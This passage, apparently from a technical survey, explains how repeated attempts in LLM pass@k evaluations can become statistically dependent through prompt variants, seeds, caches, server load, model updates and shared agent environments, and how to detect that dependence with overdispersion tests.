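For the same number of attempts, using prompt variants can take more compute than repeating the original prompt, because writing the variants takes extra model calls and some variants are longer. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compared methods on HumanEval with the same number of prompt tokens. Repeating the original prompt did best, followed by adding random typos, while splitting the same text into tokens in unusual ways did worst.

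### Other explanations for the gains

Attempts on a given problem can be independent whether the prompt is repeated or paraphrased, so such gains do not show that repeated attempts with one prompt depend on each other. Repeating the original wording gives independent attempts at that wording's success rate, and drawing a fresh paraphrase each time gives independent attempts at the pool's mean rate. As in Jeong's argument about temperature, pass@k for a given problem depends only on the success rate, so paraphrasing helps if and only if the pool's mean rate is higher than the original's.

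Dalal and colleagues calculate pass@k by estimating one mean success rate for the original and one for the variants, then putting each into 1 − (1 − p)^k. They also explain why variants might have a higher mean rate on hard problems even if rewriting is as likely to hurt as to help. Suppose each rewrite shifts the success rate by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, but the rate cannot go below 0 or above 1. A problem with an original rate of 0 then has a mean rate of 0.05 across variants, and its pass@10 rises from 0 to 0.40. The mean rate on very easy problems falls by the same amount, but their pass@10 hardly changes.

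Paraphrases can also raise the mean success rate by adding useful information. Suppose every faithful wording of a problem has a success rate of 0.01, but 1% of paraphrases reveal the solution. Using a new paraphrase for each attempt raises pass@100 from 0.634 to 0.866, even though the faithful wordings all have the same success rate.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that useful content in prompts matters more than variety. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, adding problem-solving instructions to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's pass@100 from 0.821 to 0.899. Assigning the model various roles gave 0.826, and adding nonsense verse gave 0.816. In another test, prompts with suggested solution ideas did better than rephrased prompts. But hints can't fully explain wording effects, because Zhang and colleagues changed success rates by adding random made-up words that contained no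 hints.

Using paraphrases can also change how often a model answers. Faghih and colleagues had models write paraphrases of a factual question and read them before answering. GPT-3.5-turbo's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it left far fewer questions unanswered.

A faulty paraphrase may change the task. Security experts who checked the coding variants for Dalal and colleagues judged that 6% were not equivalent to the original, for example because they were easier or harder. Faulty paraphrases accounted for few of the changes in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), which tested a model that answers questions about medical images. Rewording the questions changed 114 of 861 predictions by a fine-tuned version of the model, and only ten of those changes came from rewrites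 that altered the question's meaning.

The harm from a faulty paraphrase depends on how many attempts use it. If 6% of paraphrases make a problem unsolvable and the rest give each attempt a 0.01 chance of success, pass@1,000 is above 0.999 if each attempt uses a new paraphrase but only 0.94 if all attempts share one.

### Comparing methods with the same mean rate

To isolate the effect of sharing a wording, an evaluator needs several attempts with each of many wordings on every problem. The evaluator can then compare drawing one wording at random for all k attempts with drawing a new one for each attempt. Both methods use the same pool, so they have the same mean success rate on every problem and include hints and faulty paraphrases equally often. Any difference in pass@k beyond sampling error comes from sharing. Removing the hints and faulty paraphrases beforehand would show whether faithful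 wordings alone differ enough to affect pass@k in this way.

Making only one attempt per wording is not enough. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, studied agents that fix bugs, and varied the surrounding code instead of the prompt. For each task, they ran an agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewrites that behave identically. If σ² is the variance of success rates between rewrites and ν is the average variance of one run on a given rewrite, then R runs spread over N rewrites estimate the mean rate with variance

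σ²/N + ν/R.

For a fixed R, this is smallest when every run uses a new rewrite, so their design gives the most precise estimate of the mean. But with one run per rewrite, the number of successes is binomial whatever σ² is, so the design can't measure how much the rewrites differ.

Across 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, Mahmud and colleagues found that the mean success rate fell by at most 6.7 points. On individual tasks, changes ranged from a 50-point drop to a 55-point gain. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only 14 of 432 cases, so chance could explain most of the smaller changes.

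Dalal and colleagues ran one experiment with several attempts per wording. For each of two models, they took one coding problem and one hacking challenge, generated 30 variants of each, discarded those that experts had rejected, and made 50 attempts at each remaining variant. In all four cases, success rates varied more between variants than binomial sampling would predict (p < 0.0005). This is good evidence that q differs between versions that experts consider equivalent. However, the variants changed the story as well as the wording, and in the hacking challenges they changed the design of the target program. The experiment also covered only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so it doesn't show how much q varies when success is rare.

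The private problem set comes close to an equal-mean comparison, because pass@1 was nearly the same for repeated and varied prompts. At k = 20, varied prompts were better by 5.4 points for Claude and 2.0 points for o3-mini. The method probably exaggerates these gains, partly because the repeated prompt was always the variant with the median success rate. If a model can solve only a few variants of a hard problem, the median rate is zero, but a variant picked at random would sometimes be solvable.

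The other problem is that the plug-in formula tends to underestimate pass@k, especially with fewer attempts. Dalal and colleagues estimated the repeated variant's rate from 20 attempts and the mean rate of the other 24 variants from 480. If the true rate were 0.02 for every variant, the formula would give an average pass@20 of about 0.23 from 20 attempts and 0.33 from 480, so varying the prompt would appear to raise pass@20 by about ten percentage points even though wording had no effect. Choosing the repeated variant at random and using the unbiased estimator would fix both problems, and 20 attempts at each of the 25 variants provide enough data for this.

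Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with solution ideas instead of paraphrases. GPT-3.5-turbo generated ideas for each HumanEval problem, and GPT-4o-mini attempted the problems using 1, 50 or 100 different ideas. Pass@k was noticeably lower with one idea than with 50 or 100. Because each problem had its own ideas, the result doesn't depend on one unlucky choice. This suggests that basing every attempt on the same idea lowers pass@k, unless the single ideas were worse on average than the others.

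To attribute a difference in pass@k to dependence between attempts, the mean rates have to match on each problem, not only over the whole benchmark. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) varied the way two small models began their answers, which gave a higher pass@k than raising the temperature did for k between 8 and 32. But varying the openings largely preserved pass@1, while the higher temperatures noticeably lowered it. Even equal pass@1 wouldn't have been enough, because two methods can match on pass@1 and differ greatly at large k without any dependence between attempts, as Mistral's results at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.6 showed.

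## Seeds, caches, serving conditions and shared environments

The software that runs a model can make attempts depend on each other even when the prompt and temperature stay the same. It may return the same answer twice, fail for an hour, or leave one attempt's files available to a later attempt. Some researchers also link attempts deliberately, to get at least one success from fewer attempts.

### Seeds

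A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. If an evaluator sends one request 100 times with the same seed, the result can be 100 copies of a single attempt. In that case, ρ within the batch is 1, and pass@100 is no higher than pass@1.

Providers don't promise exact copies. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort. Outputs will mostly be identical if the seed, the other settings and a code that identifies the server configuration all match. Microsoft offers the same feature and warns that longer outputs are generally less reproducible. A batch with one seed might therefore contain many copies and a few variants, which is still far from independent. (OpenAI has since deprecated the setting in one of its interfaces, according to a forum post titled *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*.)

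Duplicates can also arise when nobody chooses a seed. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, the seed defaults to 0. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results therefore stay consistent between runs of the program, even at temperatures above zero. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts, restarts the program and sends the same 100 requests again may record 200 attempts when only 100 are distinct.

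Reusing a list of seeds across problems is much less harmful. If an evaluator uses seeds 1 to 100 on every problem, the attempts at any one problem all have different seeds, so they are still independent. Attempts at different problems that share a seed are linked, but probably only weakly, because the same random number selects different words after different prompts. Any such link could change the margin of error of the benchmark average, but not its expected value.

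### Caches

Servers and evaluation software use two kinds of cache, and only one of them copies answers. Prefix caching, which doesn't, stores the intermediate results of processing a prompt so that the server can reuse them when another request begins with the same text. This saves a lot of computation when 100 attempts share a prompt. The software still draws each word of every answer afresh, so the attempts remain independent. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* states that the technique doesn't change outputs, and OpenAI turns it on by default for supported models.

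Response caching stores a model's answer and returns it when the same request comes in again. NVIDIA's evaluation software looks up each request by a hash, a short code computed from the request's contents. If it finds a match, it returns the stored answer without calling the model, so identical requests can all get the same old answer.

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, by default prevents repetitions of a problem from sharing one cached answer. UK AISI's *Caching* explains that the framework looks up stored answers partly by epoch number, which identifies the repetition, so ten repetitions get ten separate answers. An evaluator can switch this protection off, and it doesn't apply between runs. Stored answers last a week by default, so someone who turns on caching and repeats an evaluation the next day will get the first day's answers again.

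### Ten attempts recorded as twenty

Suppose a problem has a success rate of 0.1. An evaluator makes ten attempts, then repeats the evaluation to get ten more, but the cache returns the first ten answers again. The record shows 20 attempts, but it contains only the original ten answers, each recorded twice.

| k | Expected estimate from the 20 records | True pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
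| 5 | 0.375 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.551 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 0.651 | 0.878 |

At k = 20, the Chen estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The 20 records contain only ten distinct attempts, so the estimate averages 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.651, instead of 1 − 0.9^20, or 0.878. The error is smaller for small k because a few records picked at random seldom include both copies of an attempt.

The estimated single-attempt rate is still unbiased, since the cache copies successes and failures alike, but its variance is 0.009, twice the 0.0045 that 20 independent attempts would give. Each record has a correlation of 1 with one of the other 19 and 0 with the rest, so the average ρ is 1/19, and the design effect, the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance, is 1 + 19 × (1/19) = 2.

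Recording where each answer came from is safer than deleting repeated texts, because some repeats may come from independent attempts, and deleting those would change the estimated success rate. NVIDIA's software, for instance, marks answers that it took from the cache.

### How server load changes outputs

Identical requests often produce different text, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to how busy the server is.

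Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the rounding loses the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number it handles at once affects how it splits up long sums. A change in load can therefore shift the logits slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift may reverse their order, and the rest of the text can then differ.

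A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same results, but an individual user's results can vary because they can't see or control what everyone else is sending. Thinking Machines Lab found that a common explanation for this variation, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, plays no part in the usual calculations.

To measure the effect, the company requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this split would not have affected a score for accuracy. After the company rewrote the calculations so that load no longer affected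 the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Timing determines whether this variation makes attempts dependent. Requests that a server processes together run under the same load, and most of the routines involved give the same result regardless of a request's position in the batch. Identical requests that start and finish together would therefore tend to produce the same output, while requests hours apart would run under different loads. Suppose that at temperature zero a model solves a problem under 30% of load conditions. The pass@10 is 0.3 if all ten requests share one condition, and 0.972 if each request's condition is drawn independently.

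At the temperatures that evaluators normally use for pass@k, the effect should be negligible, because a rounding difference barely changes a token's probability and each attempt draws its own random numbers. Bay and Yearick found a near-zero correlation between attempts in the same session, which is consistent with this.

Prefix caching can also affect rounding, because some programs add up stored and new results separately, so the claim that it leaves outputs unchanged is not always strictly true. But the rounding differences are tiny, and caching doesn't copy random draws from one attempt to another.

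Developers have since built the fix into serving software. Programmers call the property batch invariance, where "batch" means the requests a server processes together, not a batch of attempts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, another serving program. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Reproducibility* stated that reproducible results from a live server were almost impossible. The current edition says batch invariance makes them possible if the hardware and vLLM version stay the same.

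Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's initial code for batch invariance and found that outputs from every small model they tried still depended on load. They did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now lists dozens of models that pass its tests, but still describes the feature as beta.

Deterministic serving makes the choice of seeds more important. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, a fixed seed gives the same output at a temperature of 0.7 whatever else the server is doing, so 100 requests with one seed would yield 100 copies. Using 100 different seeds gives independent attempts that anyone with the same set-up can reproduce.

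### Model updates and routing

A provider can change the model behind a name without telling its users. UK AISI warns that many model names are aliases that may point to a different version after an update, and recommends using names that include a version or date. OpenAI also changes its servers' numerical configuration, which it says may happen a few times a year.

Suppose an update raises the success rate on a problem from 0.002 to 0.02 halfway through an evaluation of 1,000 attempts. The pooled rate is about 0.011, which gives a pass@100 forecast of 0.669. The correct value is 0.181 for the old version and 0.867 for the new one. Even if all the attempts are independent, half of them come from a version that users can no longer access.

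Routing creates dependence only if attempts share a route. If a provider runs two groups of servers with slightly different settings and assigns each request to a group independently at random, the number of successes remains binomial. If it sends a whole session to one group, every attempt in that session shares the same settings, which can make the outcomes dependent. A provider might do this to make prefix caching more effective, since a stored prompt is useful only on a server that can reach it. Prefix caching could therefore create some dependence indirectly, even though the cache doesn't copy output between attempts.

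Evaluators who use commercial services often can't rule these effects out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that caching or drift on a provider's servers would violate their assumption of independent runs. They also acknowledge that they didn't monitor for either. They submitted all the runs for each model and prompt as one job and don't know in what order the provider processed them. Their check of run labels therefore could not have revealed gradual drift or a condition that the whole job shared.

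A temporary slowdown in the judge's servers could also make several attempts fail together. About 7% of the runs that Zhou and colleagues analyzed failed for exceeding a time limit, and time-limit verdicts can differ between submissions of identical code.

### Agents that share an environment

Agents depend on more outside services than models that only write text do, and a failure in one of them can affect many attempts at once. Suppose an agent's success rate on a task is 0.05 when there is no outage, but 10% of the time an outage makes success impossible. If outages occur independently for each attempt, pass@100 is 0.990. If one outage covers the whole batch, pass@100 is 0.895, and pass@k cannot exceed 0.9 for any k.

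An evaluator can also cause failures by sending too many requests at once. If a service's rate limit lets through only 40 of 100 simultaneous attempts and the software scores the rest as failures, a problem with a per-attempt success rate of 0.02 has a pass@100 of 0.554 instead of 0.867. Sending the requests more slowly or retrying the blocked ones would avoid this.

Agents also change their surroundings. D'Oro and colleagues point out that the usual pass@k method was designed for generated programs, where a failed candidate leaves the problem unchanged. An agent that fails may have deleted a file or changed a setting. Suppose the success rate is 0.05 and each failure has a 10% chance of breaking the environment for every later attempt. The chance of ever succeeding is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or 0.345, even with unlimited attempts. If the evaluator restored the environment after each attempt,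 pass@100 would be 0.994.

Files left by earlier attempts can also help later ones. Suppose the success rate is 0.01 and the first agent to succeed leaves its solution in a folder, where every later agent finds it and succeeds. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is still 0.634, because the folder only helps after the first success. But the average number of successes rises from 1 to about 37. The Chen estimate of pass@10 from these 100 attempts averages about 0.60, while the chance of at least one success in ten attempts that start with an empty folder is only 0.096. The estimator fails because later attempts have a higher success rate, so the attempts are not exchangeable. An agent with a memory that persists between attempts could cause the same problem.

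Restoring the environment removes these links, but every attempt then begins from the same state. Sharing a starting state doesn't by itself make attempts dependent. As with a fixed prompt wording, all attempts have the success rate for that state, so the forecast may not hold for other states.

D'Oro and colleagues show how narrow such a forecast can be. They recorded successful runs by a frontier model and wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes regardless of what was on the screen. They prove that if an environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, a script built from k runs has an expected success rate equal to the model's pass@k.

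| Benchmark | Starting states | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Fixed | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Fixed | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Varied | 45.7% | 6.9% |

They argue that pass@k is the wrong measure for agents that operate apps, because users need each attempt to work and can't pick out the successful one afterward. The argument is convincing for an agent that sends emails or makes purchases, but less convincing for one that fixes a bug in a copy of some code, since the user can test each copy and throw away the failures.

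### Attempts linked on purpose

Some methods link attempts by design, so a pass@k forecast for independent attempts doesn't apply to them. Retries with feedback show the model its earlier errors, which should make later attempts more likely to succeed. Search methods may write the beginning of a solution once and continue it in several ways. Suppose a beginning is sound with probability 0.1 and each continuation of a sound beginning succeeds with probability 0.1, so that a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. Continuing one beginning 100 times gives a pass@100 of 0.10, compared with 0.49 for ten beginnings with ten continuations each and 0.634 for 100 separate attempts. Search improves on separate attempts only if the method can identify promising beginnings.

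Other methods try to make the attempts differ. Niculae (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, asked models for several answers one after another or as a single list, so each answer could take account of the earlier ones. These answers varied more in vocabulary and reasoning steps than separately sampled ones. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in stages instead of writing it word by word. Penalizing attempts for resembling each other raised pass@k for k up to 16 on GSM8K and HumanEval. The paper attributes the flattening of the pass@k curve without this penalty to independent attempts that keep failing in the same way, but differences in difficulty between problems would flatten it too.

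Greater variety can also lower pass@k. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) drew pools of 100 attempts at each of 50 GSM8K problems from Google's Gemma-2-9B and chose ten attempts from each pool. Ordinary sampling had a pass@10 of 0.925, while two methods that favored dissimilar attempts had 0.905 and 0.915. These methods also lowered the average success rate of the attempts from 0.68 to about 0.56, presumably because unusual answers are more often wrong.

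### Arithmetic sampling

Arithmetic sampling, also called quasi-random sampling, makes attempts more varied without changing the success rate of any single attempt. Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Arithmetic Sampling*, introduced the method, which works in three steps:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. Divide each segment in the same way for the second token, and so on. Every complete answer then has a segment as long as its probability.
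2. Place evenly spaced points on the interval, one for each attempt, and shift them all by the same random amount. Points that pass 1 start again from 0.
3. For each point, return the answer whose segment contains it.

Each point on its own is equally likely to fall anywhere, so each attempt has the same distribution as in ordinary sampling, but the points can't bunch together. Suppose the correct answers to a problem form a continuous stretch of length 0.1, and the ten points are 0.1 apart. Exactly one point always lands in the stretch, so pass@10 is 1, compared with 0.651 for independent attempts. This is a practical version of the earlier procedure that put exactly one success into every ten attempts, and ρ is again −1/9.

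The benefit depends on where the correct answers lie in the interval. Even spacing hardly matters if they occupy many tiny, scattered segments, and it lowers pass@k if the segments happen to have the same spacing as the attempts. For example, with ten correct segments of length 0.01, spaced 0.1 apart, the ten attempts would all succeed or all fail, and pass@10 would be 0.1.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (*QuasiMoTTo*, 2026) prove an upper limit on pass@k for any method that leaves each attempt's success rate p unchanged. The chance of at least one success can't exceed the sum of the attempts' separate chances, so pass@k is at most kp, or 1 if kp exceeds 1. The gap between this limit and independent sampling is widest at k = 1/p, where the limit is 1 and independent attempts reach about 0.63 if p is small. A method that achieved the limit would reach 0.63 with 37% fewer attempts.

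Li and colleagues tested the method on number puzzles, mazes, Sudoku and one-dimensional pattern puzzles, using models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. It matched the pass@k of independent sampling with 25–47% fewer attempts and often came close to the ceiling. Both methods used the same model, prompt and temperature, so their mean success rates were equal on every problem and the gain came only from dependence between attempts. But the answers were short, limited to 32 tokens on two tasks and 280 on the others. Correct long solutions can take so many forms that they may be widely scattered, and Li and colleagues leave long reasoning to future work.

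Earlier studies measured other benefits of arithmetic sampling. In machine translation, Vilnis and colleagues found that it halved the standard deviation of an estimated average quality score with about 16 or more samples. The best translation in each set scored nearly one point higher on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations, while the average score stayed about the same. In *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) tested it with majority votes among 40 answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma-7B and 3.25 for Llama-2-7B. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose by only 0.1 and 1.05 points, and they attribute these smaller gains to the small number of possible answers.

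Arithmetic sampling also needs its own way of estimating pass@k. Suppose the correct answers form one stretch of length 0.25 and an evaluator uses eight points. Exactly two attempts succeed, so the Chen estimate of pass@4 is 1 − C(6,4)/C(8,4), or 0.786. That is correct for four attempts picked at random from the eight, but an evaluator who planned only four attempts would space the points 0.25 apart. One of them would always succeed, so pass@4 would be 1. Li and colleagues therefore calculate pass@4 from every second point, which gives the same spacing as a fresh set of four.

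## How dependence between attempts is detected and measured

A single batch can't reveal the effect of a condition that all its attempts share, so an evaluator needs several batches of attempts at the same problem, run under conditions that vary from batch to batch. The evaluator can then check whether the success counts vary more across batches than binomial counts would.

### Designing the batches

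Prompt wording and session (one continuous period of running the model) might both affect the results. If each wording runs in its own session, a difference between batches could come from either. Running every wording in every session separates the two effects. With five wordings and four sessions, this makes 20 batches, and each wording is tested under the same four sets of session conditions.

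In their LeetCode study, Zhou and colleagues sent the runs for each model and prompt to the provider as a separate job, which mixed the effect of the prompt with the effect of the job. If a model did better on a problem with one prompt, the prompt might have helped, or that job might have run under better conditions.

If the evaluator finishes all the attempts with wording A before starting wording B, a server that slows down toward the end of the session will make wording B look worse. Running the attempts in random order spreads the slowdown over all the wordings. To measure the effect of time, the evaluator can then divide each session into blocks by start time.

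Detecting and measuring dependence requires good records. For each attempt, the evaluator should save the problem, prompt wording, temperature, seed, session, start time, any code that identifies the server's configuration, and whether the answer came from a cache. These details are easy to save but may be impossible to recover later.

### Testing for overdispersion

Suppose 20 batches of 50 attempts at one problem average 5 successes each, and the 20 counts have a variance of 9. The overall success rate is 0.1, so binomial counts would have a variance of 50 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5. The dispersion, the observed variance divided by the binomial variance, is 2.0.

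Pearson's chi-squared test shows how often chance alone would produce this much variation. It adds up the squared differences between the counts and their mean, then divides by the binomial variance:

X² = Σ(K − 5)² / 4.5 = 19 × 9 / 4.5 = 38.

If the counts were binomial, X² would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of batches. It would average 19 and reach 38 only about 0.6% of the time, so a value of 38 is fairly strong evidence that the attempts in a batch share something besides the problem.

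The dispersion estimates the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Setting 1 + 49ρ equal to 2 gives a ρ of about 0.020, with the batch as the group. Bay and Yearick recommend a standard estimator from the analysis of variance, which they apply to attempts grouped by problem. It works equally well for batches at one problem:

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (n − 1)MSW].

MSB is n times the variance of the batches' success rates, and MSW is the average variance of single outcomes within a batch. If attempts are independent, both have the same expected value, so the numerator, MSB − MSW, averages zero. In the example, MSB is 50 × 0.0036 = 0.18 and MSW is 0.088, which again gives a ρ of 0.020. For batches of unequal size, an average batch size replaces n.

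Tarone's test is an alternative designed to detect the kind of overdispersion that a beta-binomial distribution produces. Its statistic is

Z = [Σ(K − ns)² / (s(1 − s)) − Σn] / √(2Σn(n − 1)),

where s is the overall success rate and the sums run over batches. Here Z is (1,900 − 1,000)/313, or 2.9, and a normal distribution gives a one-sided p of 0.002. When all batches are the same size, Z and X² contain the same information. The two p-values differ because the normal approximation ignores the long upper tail of the chi-squared distribution, so 0.006 is more trustworthy with only 20 batches.

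The estimate of ρ can be imprecise even when the p-value is small. If the batch counts are roughly bell-shaped, the 95% interval for the dispersion runs from about 1.2 to 4.3, which corresponds to ρ between 0.003 and 0.067.

### Dividing a fixed number of attempts

An evaluator could divide 1,000 attempts at one problem into a few large batches or many small ones. The table shows the approximate chance that Pearson's test detects a true ρ of 0.02 at the 5% level.

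| Batches × attempts per batch | Expected dispersion | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 200 | 4.98 | 75% |
| 10 × 100 | 2.98 | 77% |
| 20 × 50 | 1.98 | 71% |
| 100 × 10 | 1.18 | 34% |

Small batches detect dependence poorly because the design effect grows with batch size. Using very few batches is also risky, since they may all happen to run under the same conditions. Even the better designs miss a ρ of 0.02 about a quarter of the time, so finding no significant overdispersion on one problem is weak evidence of independence. An evaluator who repeats the experiment on many problems can add up the X² values and degrees of freedom across problems. Each problem must keep its own mean, or differences in difficulty will count as overdispersion.

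Dependence is much harder to detect when successes are rare. Suppose 1,000 attempts are run in 20 batches of 50, and only two succeed. The strongest possible evidence of dependence would be both successes falling in the same batch, but this would happen by chance 4.9% of the time. Three successes would all fall in one batch by chance 0.24% of the time. A problem with no successes provides no information about dependence.

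The chi-squared approximation is unreliable for hard problems. A permutation test avoids this approximation. It shuffles each problem's outcomes among its batches thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data are at least as clustered as the real data. The evaluator can add up the clustering over many hard problems, since each may have only two or three successes.

### Finding which condition matters

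Overdispersion shows that something differs between batches, and the crossed design helps to identify it. In the example, suppose the 20 batches came from five wordings in each of four sessions. The evaluator can split the X² of 38 into a part for differences between wordings, a part for differences between sessions and a remainder. One possible result is:

| Source of variation | Part of X² | Degrees of freedom | p |
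|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 24 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Session | 3 | 3 | 0.39 |
| Remainder | 11 | 12 | 0.53 |

Each part should be close to its degrees of freedom if the corresponding condition has no effect. Here only the part for wording is clearly larger. After subtracting sampling noise, the success rates of different wordings have a standard deviation of about 0.047 around the mean of 0.1, which gives a ρ of about 0.025 for attempts that share a wording. If each wording had been run in its own sessions, the same 20 counts could not have separated the effect of wording from the effect of session.

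### Difficulty, batches and single attempts

Wang estimates the two variances introduced earlier, B between problems and W between attempts at a fixed problem, and calls them data noise and prediction noise, respectively.

An average over five answers still contains some random variation, so these averages vary more across questions than the true success rates do. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the excess, which is the prediction noise divided by the number of answers per question. The correction matters most when data noise is small, as it is for the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. On 500 mathematics problems with five answers each, omitting the correction produced an error of about 70% in the estimated data noise. Adding more questions doesn't reduce this error, because every question contributes the same bias.

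Wang assumes that a model's answers to a given question are independent. If they instead share a hidden condition, and each question has only one batch, the method counts that condition's effect as data noise, because the condition shifts the batch's average just as an easier or harder question would. Duplicate answers have the same effect. If a cache returned one answer five times for every question, prediction noise would be zero and all the variance would appear to come from the questions.

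Something similar may have happened in Wang's data, where Llama models served with vLLM gave more deterministic answers than expected and therefore had more data noise than other models. Wang thinks faulty settings were the likely cause.

To separate the effects, an evaluator needs to measure variation between problems, between batches of attempts at the same problem, and between attempts in the same batch. Wang notes that choices such as prompt formatting and answer extraction also add noise, which researchers can measure by changing the choice and drawing new answers to each question.

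### The five-session measurement

Bay and Yearick provide the most direct evidence about repeated attempts under fixed conditions. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempt 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions, for a total of 640,000 attempts, at a temperature of 0.8. For each problem, they measured how much the success rate varied between sessions and subtracted the variation expected from binomial sampling. The resulting ρ, which treats the attempts at one problem in one session as a group, was close to zero, at 0.0007 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009).

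This effect is very small for a batch of 256 attempts, with a design effect of 1.18. On a problem with a success rate of 0.5, the underlying rate would vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Sampling noise in a session of 256 attempts is more than twice as large, at 3.1 points, so the effect is detectable only when many problems are combined.

Bay and Yearick conclude that running the model again does not change the success rate beyond sampling noise, but their interval excludes zero, so taken literally the result is a slight dependence. Estimates this small are also sensitive to how they are calculated. An estimate of ρ for a single problem can be negative by chance, and Bay and Yearick advise setting negative estimates to zero. That does little harm to one final figure, but doing it for each problem before averaging would produce a false ρ of about 0.001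 from five sessions of 256 independent attempts.

The correlation between attempts in the same session was 0.401 when calculated directly and 0.402 when predicted from separate estimates for problems and sessions. This agreement is weak evidence about dependence, because differences in problem difficulty account for nearly all of both numbers and sessions contribute only about 0.0004.

The measurement covers one small model at one temperature with one prompt format. Bay and Yearick's other data, with 10,000 attempts per problem, can't extend it because they treat those attempts as independent by construction and use them only to measure differences between problems.

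### Tests based on run order

When an evaluation has only one batch per problem, the order of the attempts can still provide some evidence of dependence. If conditions drift during a batch, attempts close together in time should agree more often than attempts far apart.

Zhou and colleagues tried two tests of this kind on their LeetCode data, using the run numbers (1 to 5). They first checked whether any run number had an unusual pass rate. The largest gap was 0.8 percentage points with the detailed prompt and 1.4 points with the shorter one, both well within the range expected by chance (p = 0.90 and 0.56).

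In 537 cases, a model passed some of its five runs on a problem and failed others. Five runs make ten pairs, four of which have adjacent run numbers. In these cases, adjacent runs had the same outcome 49.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the other pairs. The difference is small (p = 0.09), and positive dependence between neighbouring runs would have made adjacent runs match more often than the other pairs.

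The run numbers may not have matched the order in which the provider processed the requests, so neither test could rule out drift or a condition shared by a whole job. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a cache had returned the same answer every time, ρ would be close to 1 when attempts are grouped by problem, and only Qwen-Turbo came near that, at 0.95. A model that strongly favors one answer on each problem would also produce a ρ near 1. They recommend that future studies record request times or interleave the requests.

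Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, did have the order of execution. They ran pairs and small teams of agents on thousands of generated retail and finance tasks, with a fixed program scoring the results. For 19 combinations of agent and experimental group, they calculated the autocorrelation of failures, which measures how well one outcome predicts another a given number of tasks later. They turned the results into a design effect,

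1 + 2Σ(1 − j/n)r_j,

where r_j is the autocorrelation between outcomes j tasks apart and the sum runs from j = 1 to 10.

The largest absolute autocorrelation between neighbouring tasks was 0.055. The largest design effect was 1.15, and many were below 1. If outcomes were independent, the autocorrelation in a group of 1,300 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 0.028, so a maximum of 0.055 among 19 could easily be due to chance.

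This is good evidence against short disruptions that made several tasks in a row fail, but weaker evidence about lasting changes. Suppose the failure rate had risen from 35% to 41% halfway through 6,000 tasks. The autocorrelation would be only about 0.004 at each distance, and the formula would give a design effect of 1.08 because it only includes tasks up to ten apart. Treating each half as a batch of 3,000 would give a design effect of more than 12. A condition that stayed the same throughout would not show up, because autocorrelation measures departures from the group's average. The experiment took about four hours on one day, and Bhardwaj and colleagues regard running the groups one after another as a weakness.

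Each task in the sequence was also different, so the test concerns drift across an evaluation, not repeated attempts at one problem. When two agents using the same model worked on the same task, their failures were strongly related. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if they failed independently. In that experiment, the second agent received the first one's output, which could pass on errors, but the association also appeared when the agents never saw each other's work. Some tasks were presumably harder for both agents. Without repeated attempts at each task, the data can't show whether anything besides difficulty connected the failures.

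### Overdispersion on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon

Buran and Čadek found strong overdispersion on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, which seems to conflict with this evidence of near-independence. The overdispersion could come from conditions that runs share or from agents being unusually good or bad at particular tasks.

Their basic model, with one ability score per agent and one difficulty score per task, is called a Rasch model. *CWE-bench*, a computer-security benchmark, uses the standard form. *CWE-bench* (2026) gives an agent of ability a, on a task of difficulty b, a success rate of

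1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

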